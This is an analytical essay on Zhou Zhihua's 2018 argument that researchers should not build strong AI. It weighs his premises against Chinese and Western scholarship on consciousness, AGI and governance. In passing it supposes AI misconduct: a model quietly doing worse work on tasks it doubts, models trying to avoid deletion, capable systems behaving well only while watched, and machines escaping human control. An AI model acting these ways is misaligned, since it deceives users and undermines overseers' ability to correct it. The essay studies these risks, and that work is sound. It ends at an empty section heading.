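# Zhou Zhihua's argument that AI research should not pursue strong AI

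## The 2018 essay and what Zhou means by strong AI

Strong artificial intelligence (强人工智能) means machines that would have minds, as opposed to machines that only do useful work that people need minds to do. Philosophers have debated since 1980 whether machines with minds are possible. In his 2018 essay "关于强人工智能" (On strong artificial intelligence), the Chinese computer scientist Zhou Zhihua argued that AI researchers should not try to build them, even if they could.

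Zhou has spent his career at Nanjing University, where he took all his degrees and became a full professor at 29. He works on machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data, and made his name with methods for combining many models into one and for learning from partly labelled data. According to Nanjing University's *Professor Zhi-Hua Zhou, Active Both in Cutting-Edge Research and Science Popularization*, an English version of a profile that People's Daily ran on 15 November 2017, he became interested in the subject in 1995, when as an undergraduate he found a twelve-year-old book on it in the library. As late as 2005, people at conferences were asking him whether he wanted machines to learn to pick cotton or grapes. By 2017 he ran a laboratory with 60 graduate students, was a fellow of five international scientific associations, and had written a textbook that went through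 more than 20 printings in about a year. He also explained to lay readers on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, how Go programs work.

Zhou wrote the essay for professionals who could follow his advice. It appeared in CCCF, the magazine of the China Computer Federation, the national association of computer scientists and engineers.

Public debate about AI in China had by then been heated for two years. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie, 3–0, in May 2017. At a roundtable in *人工智能* (2017), a July feature in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报, the scholar Yu Hai said the Ke Jie match had made many people worry about human dignity. In a talk recorded for a Beijing technology conference in April 2017, the physicist Stephen Hawking said powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever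 to happen to humanity". The talk circulated in China as 霍金 (2017), *霍金最新演讲* (Hawking's latest talk). *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) (Does AI threaten humanity? Opinion splits in two), a news item in a Chinese science journal, described an ongoing dispute over whether to develop AI at all.

Zhou thought much of this rested on a misunderstanding. In the People's Daily profile he complained of "unrealistic fantasies" about AI and blamed them on too little popular science. *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022) records a panel discussion for the journal National Science Review in which he made a similar point. He said that most researchers only want to make helpful tools, but the public does not clearly know this and so may feel threatened. This gap between what researchers were doing and what the public feared is the most likely reason he wrote the essay.

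### The mood before the essay

Chinese computer scientists had already raised objections. In June 2015 CCCF published a column by William Wang (王威廉, 2015), *奇点理论* (Singularity theory), on whether the technological singularity was science or junk. Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, was responding to a long blog post on superintelligence by the American writer Tim Urban, which had spread on the messaging service WeChat in Chinese translation that February. Wang describes the singularity as the point at which machines reach strong AI and surpass human intelligence. The novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted in 1993 that the technical means for it would exist within thirty years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted it for 2045.

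Wang compared the idea with the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory. He found no rigorous mathematical statement of it, no measure for testing it and no repeatable experiment. He wrote that mainstream AI research had never accepted it and that nobody in the field worked on it. He saw no need at all for people to fear for their safety. Speech recognition, he wrote, worked poorly for children, old people and people with strong accents, machine translation from Chinese into English was poor, and deep learning had made no breakthrough in reasoning, planning or robotics.

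Some of this is abuse (Wang dwells on Kurzweil's 250 pills a day), and one student's polemic is thin evidence of what a profession thinks. But his report that nobody was working towards strong AI agrees with Zhou's. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?*, a February 2017 survey of Chinese AI engineering, describes Zhou as dividing the field into strong and weak AI and placing current research mainly on the weak side. Wang argued for calm because of what machines could not do in 2015, and they can now do most of it. Zhou argues instead that researchers should not build strong AI even if they could, a claim that does not become outdated as the technology improves and, if anything, matters more.

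### Zhou's definitions

In the essay, Zhou distinguishes two possible aims of AI research. Weak AI (弱人工智能) means tools that draw on intelligent behaviour to do mental work for people but have no minds of their own. Strong AI means an artefact with its own mind, consciousness and intentions that is at least as able as a human being.

Zhou often explains weak AI by comparing birds and aeroplanes. People saw birds flying and wondered whether they could make something that would help them fly. They then used aerodynamics to build the aeroplane, which flies higher and farther than a bird but is less nimble and cannot reproduce. In the 2017 profile he called AI a kind of advanced bionics, meaning engineering that takes ideas from living things. On the 2022 panel he said there is no need to demand that aircraft fly as birds do. On this view, improving a tool does not bring it closer to being an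 organism.

His account of strong AI has varied more. In the version of the profile that Nanjing University published, he treats "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" as two names for one research area, whose goal is robots as smart as people or smarter. That description does not include consciousness. By 2022 he was emphasizing it, and saw no need to create "intelligent organisms that have self-consciousness", which might disobey human beings or even take their place on the planet. The essay's definition includes both the level of ability from the 2017 interview and the consciousness from the later panel, so it matters a good deal whether a machine must have every item on the list to count as strong AI.

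### Searle's distinction and artificial general intelligence

The American philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980. Strong AI was the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things as people do. Weak AI was the modest view that programs are useful for studying the mind. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes the contrast as one between realising mental states and merely simulating them.

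Searle's argument against the strong thesis is the Chinese Room. He imagines himself shut in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that read like a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. Searle reasons that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, might understand Chinese even if he does not.

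Zhou uses "strong AI" to mean something people might build or decline to build, whereas Searle used it for a thesis that might be true or false. Ability hardly matters to Searle's thesis. His main examples were programs that answered questions about short stories, and a program that truly understood its stories would have vindicated the thesis even if it were useless for anything else. Searle also allowed that people might make a machine with a mind, because he took brains to be machines and thought another might be built with the same causal powers. He denied only that the program alone would be enough. A reader can therefore accept the whole Chinese Room argument and still have to decide whether people should try to build strong AI in Zhou's sense.

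The two men's views are closest on the difference between showing a mental state and having one. When the 2022 panel discussed affective computing, the design of systems that respond as if they had feelings, Zhou said that these were behaviours "exhibiting emotions" and that it was hard to say the systems really had any. He said something similar about intelligence, and added that computer scientists do not much care whether machines really possess it. This attitude suits someone who builds tools, but it fits less well with a prohibition that depends on whether a machine has a mind, because a researcher who never asks that question cannot tell when the work has violated it.

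Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by what a system can do. An AGI could perform the full range of human cognitive tasks, but the term leaves open whether it would be conscious. Papers differ on whether such a system counts as "strong AI". *Conscious AI* (2021), which defends the possibility of conscious machines, reserves "strong AI" for machines that actually have all human mental capacities, including phenomenal consciousness (felt experience). It defines weak AI as machines that appear to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, so an AGI without felt experience would be weak AI. Zeng and Sun (2023) would call the same system strong AI, because the survey in China they report in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* defined the term by ability alone. The Chinese engineers Liu, Zhang and colleagues (刘, 张, 2021) mix the two senses in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*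 (Technical countermeasures for the security risks of strong AI). They use 强人工智能 as the Chinese for AGI but list uncontrollable autonomous consciousness among the sources of its danger.

### Four properties and three machines

The phrase "strong AI" combines four distinct properties. General ability is the breadth of tasks that a system can do about as well as a person. Autonomy is choosing and pursuing actions without step-by-step direction. A system has self-set goals if it pursues ends that nobody gave it; working out intermediate steps towards somebody else's end does not count. Conscious experience means that there is something it is like to be the system.

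Whether a machine could in practice have some of these properties without the others is partly an open question. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) argues that consciousness and intelligence, at least, can be separated. Its example is a crowd of people organised to carry out a computation. Given enough people, the crowd could solve any problem that a computer can, but the paper holds that the crowd as a whole would feel nothing. Someone who believes that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness will reject that last claim. Sorting cases, though, only requires being able to describe a machine that has some of the properties and lacks the others.

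| Machine | General ability | Autonomy | Self-set goals | Conscious experience | Strong AI in Zhou's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Go program | No | Only within a game | No | No reason to think so | No |
| A 2026 language-model agent working alone for a day | Broad but uneven | Yes | Not in the ordinary case | Disputed | Probably not |
| An imagined conscious machine that only obeys | Yes, by assumption | Yes, under orders | No | Yes, by assumption | Unclear |

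AlphaGo is easy to classify as weak AI under Zhou's definition, despite the alarm it caused. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned by playing against itself without any human games and found moves that no human player had thought of, but its designers fixed what counted as winning. A 2016 Chinese essay on strong AI, 人民论坛网's *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (How "strong AI" will change the world), also classes AlphaGo as weak AI because it is a tool. It adds that even a machine able to pass for human in conversation would not necessarily have intentions or felt experience.

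The language-model agent is a harder case. Suppose a user leaves it with a programming job for a day, and it makes a plan, drops it when a test fails, and makes another. In a thin sense it had intentions, since it kept choosing steps to reach a result. If "its own intentions" means ends that did not come from the user or the developer, it ordinarily had none. On consciousness, *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes a 2023 study that checked AI systems against indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness. No system had more than a few of the indicators, though the study concluded that engineers could build most of them individually with existing techniques. Those systems are several generations older than a 2026 agent, so the findings are only weak evidence about the agent.

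If strong AI requires everything on Zhou's list, the agent is weak AI unless it turns out to be conscious, however much it can do and however long it runs unsupervised. But on the panel that Zhao recorded, Zhou says he wants tools "that obey and help humans", which suggests a different test. An agent that departed from its instructions would fail that test whether or not it was conscious.

An obedient conscious machine presents the opposite problem. If its mind came from its program alone, it would be what Searle's strong thesis says is possible. It has the mind, consciousness and ability that Zhou's definition requires, and lacks only intentions of its own. His 2022 wording also leaves unclear whether he objects to such a machine. "Organisms that have self-consciousness, that may disobey" could mean that any self-conscious machine may disobey, in which case a reliably obedient one could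 not exist. It could also mean that he objects only to self-conscious machines that may disobey, in which case an obedient one would be permissible. The first reading needs a link between consciousness and disobedience, which Zhou did not supply on the panel.

The table omits another kind of machine, one that has no conscious experience but pursues goals nobody gave it. It could disobey people and displace them, which is what Zhou said he feared, but his definition, read literally, would not count it as strong AI.

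## The argument, premise by premise

Zhou's case against strong AI comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Mainstream AI research does not aim at strong AI, and its successes have come from weak AI.
2. Progress in present techniques will not produce strong AI by itself.
3. People could not rely on a machine with its own will and at least human ability to serve them.
4. Tools without minds give people the benefits they want from AI.

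Researchers should therefore not build strong AI, even if they can.

Zhou cites Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, who had reported little progress towards strong AI and hardly any serious activity. Zhou rejects the idea that difficulty is the only thing keeping researchers away. He asks serious researchers who believe that their efforts would succeed not to touch strong AI.

Researchers who expect to fail have a different reason to stay away. Lin Zuoquan (2025), a computer scientist at Peking University, advises young researchers in his essay *人工意识* (Artificial consciousness) not to make conscious AI their life's goal, since they may not live to see it. Taken literally, Zhou's request does not cover a researcher who gives the project a one-in-twenty chance of success. But if the danger is that machines will take humanity's place, one in twenty is far too high, so Zhou's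 reasons apply to this researcher too.

Zhou's remarks about the goals of mainstream researchers serve mainly to calm the public, since the goals researchers have say little about the goals they ought to have. His claim about present techniques matters more, because if strong AI could appear as a by-product of ordinary work, a rule against trying to build it would not prevent it. The moral argument depends on his claims that strong AI would be an unreliable servant and that tools are sufficient, together with a principle he leaves unstated, that people should not run a grave risk for benefits they can get safely.

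Zhou repeated most of this on the 2022 panel, but in milder terms. In 2018 he held that researchers should not build strong AI, and in 2022 he said only that there "seems no need" to try. The later statement is weaker if read strictly, because something unnecessary may still be permissible. But it was a spoken remark and the fear behind it was the same, so his view had probably not changed. Zhao records that another panellist, Tieniu Tan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed with Zhou and went further, saying that an AI that reproduced human intelligence as a whole was "neither possible nor necessary". Zhou did not take up the claim of impossibility.

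### What researchers aim at

Zhou described the field of 2018 fairly. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), which proposes a systems-engineering route to strong AI, says that AGI research was outside mainstream AI and credits the success of weak AI to researchers who had scaled down their ambitions. Ye Liangfang, a law professor at Zhejiang University, likewise wrote in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?, 2019) that practical developers had long since given up the dream of strong AI. He quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which says that most researchers do not mind whether people call a program's intelligence simulated or real, so long as the program works. DeepMind and OpenAI were exceptions even then, since both had declared general intelligence to be their goal.

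Those exceptions now lead the field. Lin attributes most talk of AGI to faith or commercial interest, but he lists Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, among the prominent people who say it can be achieved, some of them within about ten years. They may be wrong about the dates, but they are clearly aiming for AGI. Lin also describes a five-level scale that OpenAI has proposed for measuring progress towards it. Some Chinese researchers have the same aim. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a January 2025 interview in which the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu urged China to explore several routes to general AI at once, including models of human cognition and learning from "small data".

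Zhou's defender can reply that general ability is not consciousness. Li (2024) argues in *Theory of Cognitive Relativity* that people who think strong AI is about to arrive have misunderstood it, because its core is consciousness rather than powerful function. On that reading, the leading laboratories are still building weak AI, however capable their systems are.

Lin doubts that intelligence and consciousness can be separated so neatly. He notes that the published scales for measuring progress towards AGI leave out consciousness, and he thinks the researchers who devised them do not dare to mention it. In his view an AGI would certainly be conscious. He accepts that some intelligence works without awareness. Babies learn and remember soon after birth, but clear evidence of self-awareness, such as recognising themselves in a mirror, appears only at 18 to 24 months. For the higher abilities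 he reasons mostly from humans, in whom intelligence and consciousness occur together. Humans are only one case, which is weak evidence for a claim about all minds, and Lin himself stresses that machines such as AlphaGo match human results using methods unlike those of humans.

The premise still holds in a narrow form, since few researchers set out to build a conscious machine. Li is an exception, and his paper ends with a new approach to machine consciousness. In 2018, Zhou was asking his colleagues to refrain from something hardly any of them were doing. If general ability turns out to bring consciousness, the same advice would now require the largest companies in the field to abandon their main project.

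### Whether strong AI could arrive unsought

In *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"*, Bin Liu (2021) agrees with Zhou that successes in image recognition, game playing or protein structure prediction do not add up to strong AI. Liu treats weak and strong AI as separate research paradigms. *Toward the Starting Line* likewise considers whether small steps in mainstream work could gradually lead to AGI, and concludes that AGI needs a change of paradigm.

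The history of deep learning that Zhou gave on the panel seems at first to support his argument. Until 2005, he said, nobody knew how to train a neural network with more than five layers. Training passes a correction signal back through the network, and the signal faded before it reached the early layers. Researchers got round this by training one layer at a time, then joining the layers and adjusting the whole network, which Zhou called a computational trick. Attempts to copy the timed pulses of real neurons, by contrast, had brought very limited success in half a century. On this account, the field has advanced through mathematics and engineering, not by getting closer to copying the brain.

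But a mind may not have to be a copy of a brain, and the same history shows that researchers are bad at predicting where their methods will lead. About twenty years after researchers devised a trick for training deeper networks, programs can work on software for a day without help. Few of the people who devised the trick expected that, and today's researchers are poorly placed to say what current methods will never produce.

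Autonomy is the part of strong AI most likely to emerge without anyone intending it. Lin describes experiments in which language models accurately described their own behaviour without help from the context, and he suggests that such models might try to avoid being deleted. Autonomy could also appear in more ordinary work. A model trained both to complete tasks and to care about ethics might do worse work on a task it has doubts about, without telling the user.

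Such behaviour would not be evidence of consciousness. The doubts would also come from values that developers trained into the model, so it would not have set its own goals in the full sense. Still, nobody would have asked for a tool that quietly does less than its users want, and Zhou's comparison of AI with aircraft does not account for such a tool.

Consciousness might also arise without anyone intending it, though this is more speculative. Lin discusses a "machine consciousness hypothesis", on which a sufficiently intelligent system could develop a non-human form of consciousness from its own architecture and changing states. Such a system would have something like the functions of human consciousness but not human subjective experience, so it is unclear whether this would count as felt experience in Zhou's sense. Lin leaves the matter open and expects no conscious AI within ten years.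 Zhou's premise therefore looks doubtful for autonomy and unproven for consciousness. This weakens his argument, because a rule about what researchers try to build is enough only if strong AI never arises unintentionally.

### Servants with wills of their own

Zhou's fear is easy to share, because a being with its own purposes and abilities at least equal to ours has no obvious reason to serve us. Besides uncontrollable autonomous consciousness, the engineers Liu and colleagues list two sources of danger in strong AI that don't require a mind: models that nobody can interpret, and algorithms and hardware that fail. A February 2026 commentary in China Daily describes another danger of this kind. If the goals of a superintelligence differ even slightly from human values, its capability could magnify the difference into a catastrophe.

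If a company tells a very capable system to maximise a slightly wrong measure of customer satisfaction, the system will do more harm the better it pursues that goal, even if it resents no one and feels nothing. Ye quotes a writer on superintelligence who makes the general point that a mind could decide, learn and solve problems better than people while having no idea what it was doing. Ye thinks this abandons AI's original ambition to build something that thinks as people do. He may be right, but failing to think as people do would not make a machine safe.

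The existence of other unreliable machines doesn't refute Zhou's claim that machines with wills would be unreliable. But it makes his prohibition too narrow for its purpose, because researchers could obey it and still build the kind of machine he fears.

Wang and Ma, however, argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that machines could be conscious and live in harmony with people. They base the first claim on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, and the second on evolutionary theory and game theory. Game theorists have shown that self-interested parties can come to cooperate when they deal with one another repeatedly and each can reward or punish the other. But this reasoning may not apply to a machine far more able than people, which might have nothing to gain from them and nothing to fear. Zhou also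 needs to show only that nobody could count on such machines not to rebel, not that they would rebel.

A remark by the psychologist Xiaolan Fu on the 2022 panel is harder for Zhou to answer. She said that people and animals need intelligence to stay alive, whereas computers have no desire to survive and just follow instructions. Much of what makes humans bad servants, such as fear of death, pride, and the wish for a family and a home, plausibly comes from having evolved to survive. An artificial mind might have none of these traits. If so, consciousness alone is no reason to expect it to disobey, and Zhou needs evidence about which drives it would have.

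People sometimes reply that humans can always turn a machine off. Ye thinks anyone who says this while also predicting machines beyond human control has contradicted himself, because a machine that escapes control has free will and one with a master switch does not. His example is the driverless car, which does not move until a person starts it. But a machine could have a will and still be under human control, just as a prisoner has a will and is still locked up. Whether the control holds depends on the machine's abilities. A conscious machine with the abilities of a sheep would pose little threat, which is why Zhou's definition of strong AI requires "at least human ability" as well as a mind.

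Another reason not to build a conscious machine, even an obedient one, is that it might suffer, and its owner could then wrong it. Lin warns that conscious AI could bring suffering on an unimaginable scale, and asks whether such a system should have rights. This concern supports Zhou's conclusion without assuming anything about rebellion, and it is the only one that clearly depends on consciousness itself.

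### Whether tools are enough

Tan argued on the panel that people could get by comfortably with specific-purpose algorithms for different tasks. That argument is much less convincing now that more than a billion people use general-purpose models. Their popularity weakens Zhou's claim less, because a general-purpose program can still be a tool.

Fu objected that an AI agent meant to join human society as a counterpart would seem to need self-consciousness to recognise emotions and respond to them properly. Zhou's distinction between exhibiting emotion and having it is a sufficient reply for many purposes. A patient practising a difficult conversation, for example, needs the right responses, whether or not the AI feels anything. The reply is less satisfying for somebody who wants a friend, because they may want the friend's affection to be real, and better behaviour would not make it so.

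The neuroscientist Yong Gu suggested that AI needs some better-defined parts of consciousness. For example, a self-driving car has to work out what other drivers intend. He also described a robotic arm with 100 joints, built by a group at Columbia University, that moved randomly until it had formed an internal model of itself. It could then pick up balls and move them to a cup without feedback, and when the researchers altered the arm, it learned a new model. Gu compared this to the way babies become aware of their own arms. His examples support Zhou's argument more than they weaken it, because the useful part was the model, and nothing in Gu's description implies that the arm felt anything.

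Sheng He, a biophysicist on the same panel, proposed settling the question by finding out which functions depend on consciousness, though nobody has such a list. If none do, Zhou would be right that tools suffice. Otherwise, forgoing strong AI would mean giving up the functions that do. Wei Yidong (2025), a philosopher at Shanxi University, questions whether the choice has to be between tools and minds. In *人工智能发展如何抉择* (How should AI development choose?) he proposes an intermediate stage of "quasi-mind", which would interact with people and carry out cognitive tasks while avoiding the ethical difficulties of real machine consciousness. Zhou could accept most of this proposal if the quasi-minds obeyed people.

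Conscious AI could also offer scientific benefits that tools for office work cannot. Lin writes that building it could mean understanding ourselves completely, and could carry consciousness out into the universe. But building something does not guarantee an explanation of it. Large language models come close to general human intelligence, as Lin himself observes, yet they remain black boxes that have revealed no principle of intelligence. An artificial mind that emerged from the same kind of training might be just as opaque, and scientists would then understand neither it nor the human mind.

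### If others do not abstain

Even if all four premises are true, a researcher might still argue that somebody else will build strong AI anyway, and that it would be better for somebody careful to build it. Li and Zhu show that some researchers have worked on machine consciousness or general AI. In Zeng and Sun's survey, which defined strong AI by ability, most participants thought that people could and should develop it. If one laboratory's withdrawal only changes who builds strong AI first, Zhou's concern about the outcome is no longer a reason for that laboratory to withdraw.

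The excuse is weaker than it sounds, because each group that stays out removes some talent and money and may delay the result, and because every group can use the same excuse about all the others. Still, Zhou appeals to individual consciences, and the problem calls for an agreement. Li Qingcheng of Nankai University, who translated Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* into Chinese, recognized part of this problem. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* reports his view that rules built into robots, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws, are unreliable and that society would have to constrain the people who make them.

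Ye cites cloning as a precedent. Scientists may clone sheep but are strictly banned from cloning people, a ban he grounds in human dignity. Like strong AI in Zhou's conclusion, human cloning is something researchers might well achieve but should not pursue. But AI could bring great profit and military power, while human cloning would probably bring little of either.

Chinese officials have at least called for international rules. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the foreign ministry's October 2023 initiative, which supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The ministry renewed its call for a shared safety framework in July 2025. These statements concern the safe development of AI in general. A treaty against machines with minds would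 be much narrower, and its inspectors would need to know how to recognize such machines.

### A ban that nobody can check

Inspectors would have no accepted test for consciousness. Lin counts more than twenty scientific theories of it. In 2025 six laboratories published a joint test of two leading theories. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that consciousness arises when the brain makes information widely available to its different systems, and predicts activity in the frontal cortex. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system unifies its information, and predicts sustained activity towards the back of the brain. The results did not fully support either theory. Lin argues that even a complete list of the features every conscious being must have would not show whether a system is conscious, because a system might have all of them and still lack experience. He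 rejects checklists of indicators of consciousness in AI for the same reason.

Behaviour is no better a guide to whether a machine is conscious, because a machine could pass for human in conversation and feel nothing, as Zhai and Peng noted in the 2016 essay in which they classed AlphaGo as a tool. In one study that Lin cites, 67% of the public thought ChatGPT was conscious, while most researchers thought it was not.

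Zhou's rule can still guide researchers who set out to make a conscious machine, because they know their own aim and can stop without any test for consciousness. It gives no guidance to a team that wants only a better tool and may be producing a mind by accident. That team would need a rule based on things engineers can observe, such as whether a system pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists correction. Those traits also make a capable machine dangerous, whether or not it is conscious. Checking for them would be difficult too, since a capable system might behave well only while people were watching.

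## What other Chinese scholars have said

Few scholars seem to have responded directly to Zhou's 2018 essay. The clearest replies to his view came from Tieniu Tan and Xiaolan Fu on the 2022 panel, but both were answering remarks he had just made, not the essay.

Legal scholars had a reason to discuss Zhou's essay, since a successful ban on building strong AI would have made their debate about robot crime unnecessary. From 2017, when the government published a national AI plan, Chinese criminal lawyers wrote many papers on whether robots could be guilty of crimes, often assuming that strong AI was coming. Liu Yanhong (2019), a law professor at Southeast University, attacked this literature in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal studies), as did Ye Liangfang in the same year. Neither cites Zhou. Wang Yanyu (2020), of the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences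 in Beijing, discusses a dozen Chinese authors in *人工智能风险研究* (Research on AI risk), but not Zhou. His essay appeared in a magazine for computing professionals, which lawyers and historians may not read.

Most Chinese scholars who agree or disagree with Zhou have done so without addressing him. Their agreement supports his view better than agreement from followers would, but it doesn't show that he influenced them.

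### Whether anyone can build it

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later led the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), argued three years before Zhou wrote that people could build a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises his 2015 article on this "superbrain". Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to making one by approximating the brain in hardware or simulation. He argued that electronic devices can outperform neurons, and that machines can work indefinitely, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

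Machines now do many kinds of mental work better than most people, so Huang was closer to the truth than the sceptics of 2015. But they gained this ability mainly by training on enormous amounts of data, without copying the brain, much as Zhou's comparison with aircraft would suggest. Their ability also does not settle whether a machine could have a mind.

Ye says that no machine ever will. He criticises colleagues who deny that current machines can be criminals but concede that future ones might be. He thinks a machine cannot develop consciousness and nobody can install it, because human consciousness forms as a person grows up, and a machine has no such history. He also doubts that machines can acquire common sense. A three-year-old knows that picking up a toy brick does not change its colour, but a programmer would have to list for a machine everything that stays the same.

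The argument about common sense applies to handwritten programs, but language models have since learned a great deal of such knowledge from text. The argument about growing up shows at most how humans become conscious. Wang and Ma, as functionalists, would reply that the same mental state could arise in other materials. If Ye were right, though, Zhou's appeal would be pointless, because nobody could build strong AI anyway.

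Other scholars ask whether present methods lead to strong AI. Bin Liu, who defends separate research paradigms, doubts that weak AI will ever develop into strong AI. Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, also rejects the idea of a continuous path in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (Rethinking the continuity theory of AI). He disputes the view that machine learning, deep learning and instruction-tuned models are successive steps toward general intelligence. Yang finds breaks in this progression, including one where AI turns from a tool into an agent. Zhou would welcome the idea that strong AI is more than improved weak AI. But a break does not stop researchers from crossing it, and ordinary engineering has already crossed this one, since companies now sell agents.

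Wang Yanyu gives a more useful answer by distinguishing two kinds of machine. He thinks a machine that becomes conscious and sets out to control people is a philosophical idea that nobody can realise, and notes that neuroscience cannot yet explain how consciousness forms. But he considers a machine that changes its goals or forms new ones, and then acts on them, a realistic prospect. He lists seven routes to it, including programs that revise their own algorithms and groups of machines that learn from one another. Some of his evidence is weak. He cites a robot that twice tried to leave its laboratory within a week in 2016, but a navigation program and an open door would explain this just as well. Still, he is right to count a machine that forms its own goals as a kind of strong AI, which Zhou's definition does not do.

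### Whether anyone should build it

The philosophers Wang Qian and Zhang Wei start from the same principle as Zhou in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (The "possibility" and "oughtness" of AI development): people should not do everything that science makes possible. But they worry about harms that AI could cause without having a mind. They fear that it will leave people with no useful role, weaken their natural instincts, widen social injustice and erode the culture passed between generations. They want society to assess projects in advance and adjust them in stages, guided by traditional maxims such as 以道驭术, that the Way should govern technique. A ban on strong AI would prevent none of these harms, and Zhou did not propose it for that purpose.

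Huang's disagreement with Zhou goes deeper, because in 2015 he half welcomed what Zhou fears. He hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people would go beyond their physical limits and merge into its grander evolution. Zhou assumes that it would be a disaster for a machine to take humanity's place. Most people surely agree, but the fear that machines would disobey us is not an argument against welcoming a better successor. Huang had little basis for his hope either. A mind without human limits might also lack human kindness, and he conceded that he might be too optimistic and that people could meet "angels or devils". By 2024 he expected that within twenty years machines would do anything humans can, orders of magnitude faster, and he wondered what would be left for people to do.

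Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who wrote about superintelligence in 2018, holds a view closer to Zhou's. He sees the danger more in self-awareness than in ability. His view is stricter than Zhou's and harder to defend, because it would also apply to self-aware machines too weak to threaten anyone.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, comes closest to Zhou's reasoning. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he has speculated that a language model would need self-awareness to fully match human beings, but he considers this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a subjective consciousness.

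But Zhang also thinks that people who want intelligent machines must allow them some freedom and initiative, and so cannot have complete obedience. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only when robots approached human intelligence. He was talking about neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. If he is right, the choice between an obedient tool and a wilful mind is less sharp than Zhou makes it, since a useful tool already has a little of the independence that Zhou wants to keep out.

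Song-Chun Zhu wants to build general AI but dislikes the usual approach. Zhu, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to the subject, contrasts the parrot, which repeats what it has heard, with a crow that has learned from very few examples to drop nuts in the road for cars to crack. Zhu and Zhou can agree that piling up data is not enough, but Zhu concludes that researchers should pursue general AI by another route. Zhou might object to that route more strongly than to the usual one, because the crow cracks nuts out of hunger and a machine built on the same lines would have wants of its own.

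### How to meet the risk

By 2021 Huang was working on safeguards. He, Gao Wen and five others wrote the paper on the security risks of strong AI for an advisory project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In it, Liu and colleagues propose judging a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour. During research, developers would test the theory behind it, make the model interpretable, strictly limit its basic values and agree on technical standards. Once the system was in use, they would guard against human misuse and error, select its motives and give it human values. Liu and colleagues also recommend training more researchers in strong AI so that the country is ready when it comes, whereas Zhou asks those researchers to stay away from it.

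The plan has a clear advantage over abstention because it also covers machines without minds, but it is much vaguer about values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises the paper for presenting evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, as a feasible way to instil human values, then calling this extremely difficult and saying that only a software copy of a whole human brain would work. Such a copy would be an excellent candidate for strong AI in Zhou's sense, so the safeguard would consist of building the kind of AI he argues nobody should build.

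Liu Yanhong asks more generally why a strong AI that was more intelligent than people and had a will of its own would accept a legal framework that lawyers drafted for it today. By then, she writes, the AI would be considering how to legislate for humans. She compares this to making laws for aliens. Her objection applies to rules that a machine would have to choose to obey. It is weaker against values that developers build in, because a machine that really held those values would want to keep them, though people would still have to find out whether it held them. It doesn't apply to rules for the people who build machines, such as Zhou's.

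Researchers may ignore such a rule. Wang Yanyu thinks most scientists will not give up a line of work for ethical reasons, because they believe science has no forbidden zones. He describes how Joseph Redmon, the creator of the image-recognition system YOLO, left computer vision because of its uses in war and its threat to privacy. A former Google robotics researcher replied that scientists should keep working and use their influence to warn people. Collective promises have not been much more effective. In July 2018, more than 2,400 researchers and developers signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons.

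These cases are harder than Zhou's, because armies already wanted the weapons and Redmon had a career to lose, whereas most of Zhou's readers could comply without giving anything up. Giving up Wang's goal-forming machines would be a much greater sacrifice, because Wang describes ever greater autonomy as an ultimate aim of AI research, and a field that accepted a ban on it would have to change direction.

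Several Chinese scientists have looked for a position between preparing for strong AI and abstaining from it. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4, though he later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. BAAI's modest output of safety research suggests that it has built few such defences. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, and his laboratory does much more safety research than BAAI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in 2026 for slowing the development of superintelligence. A slowdown would affect the leading companies more than Zhou Zhihua's rule does, because it would apply whether or not a system is conscious, but it would still allow them to develop superintelligence later.

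### The 2021 survey

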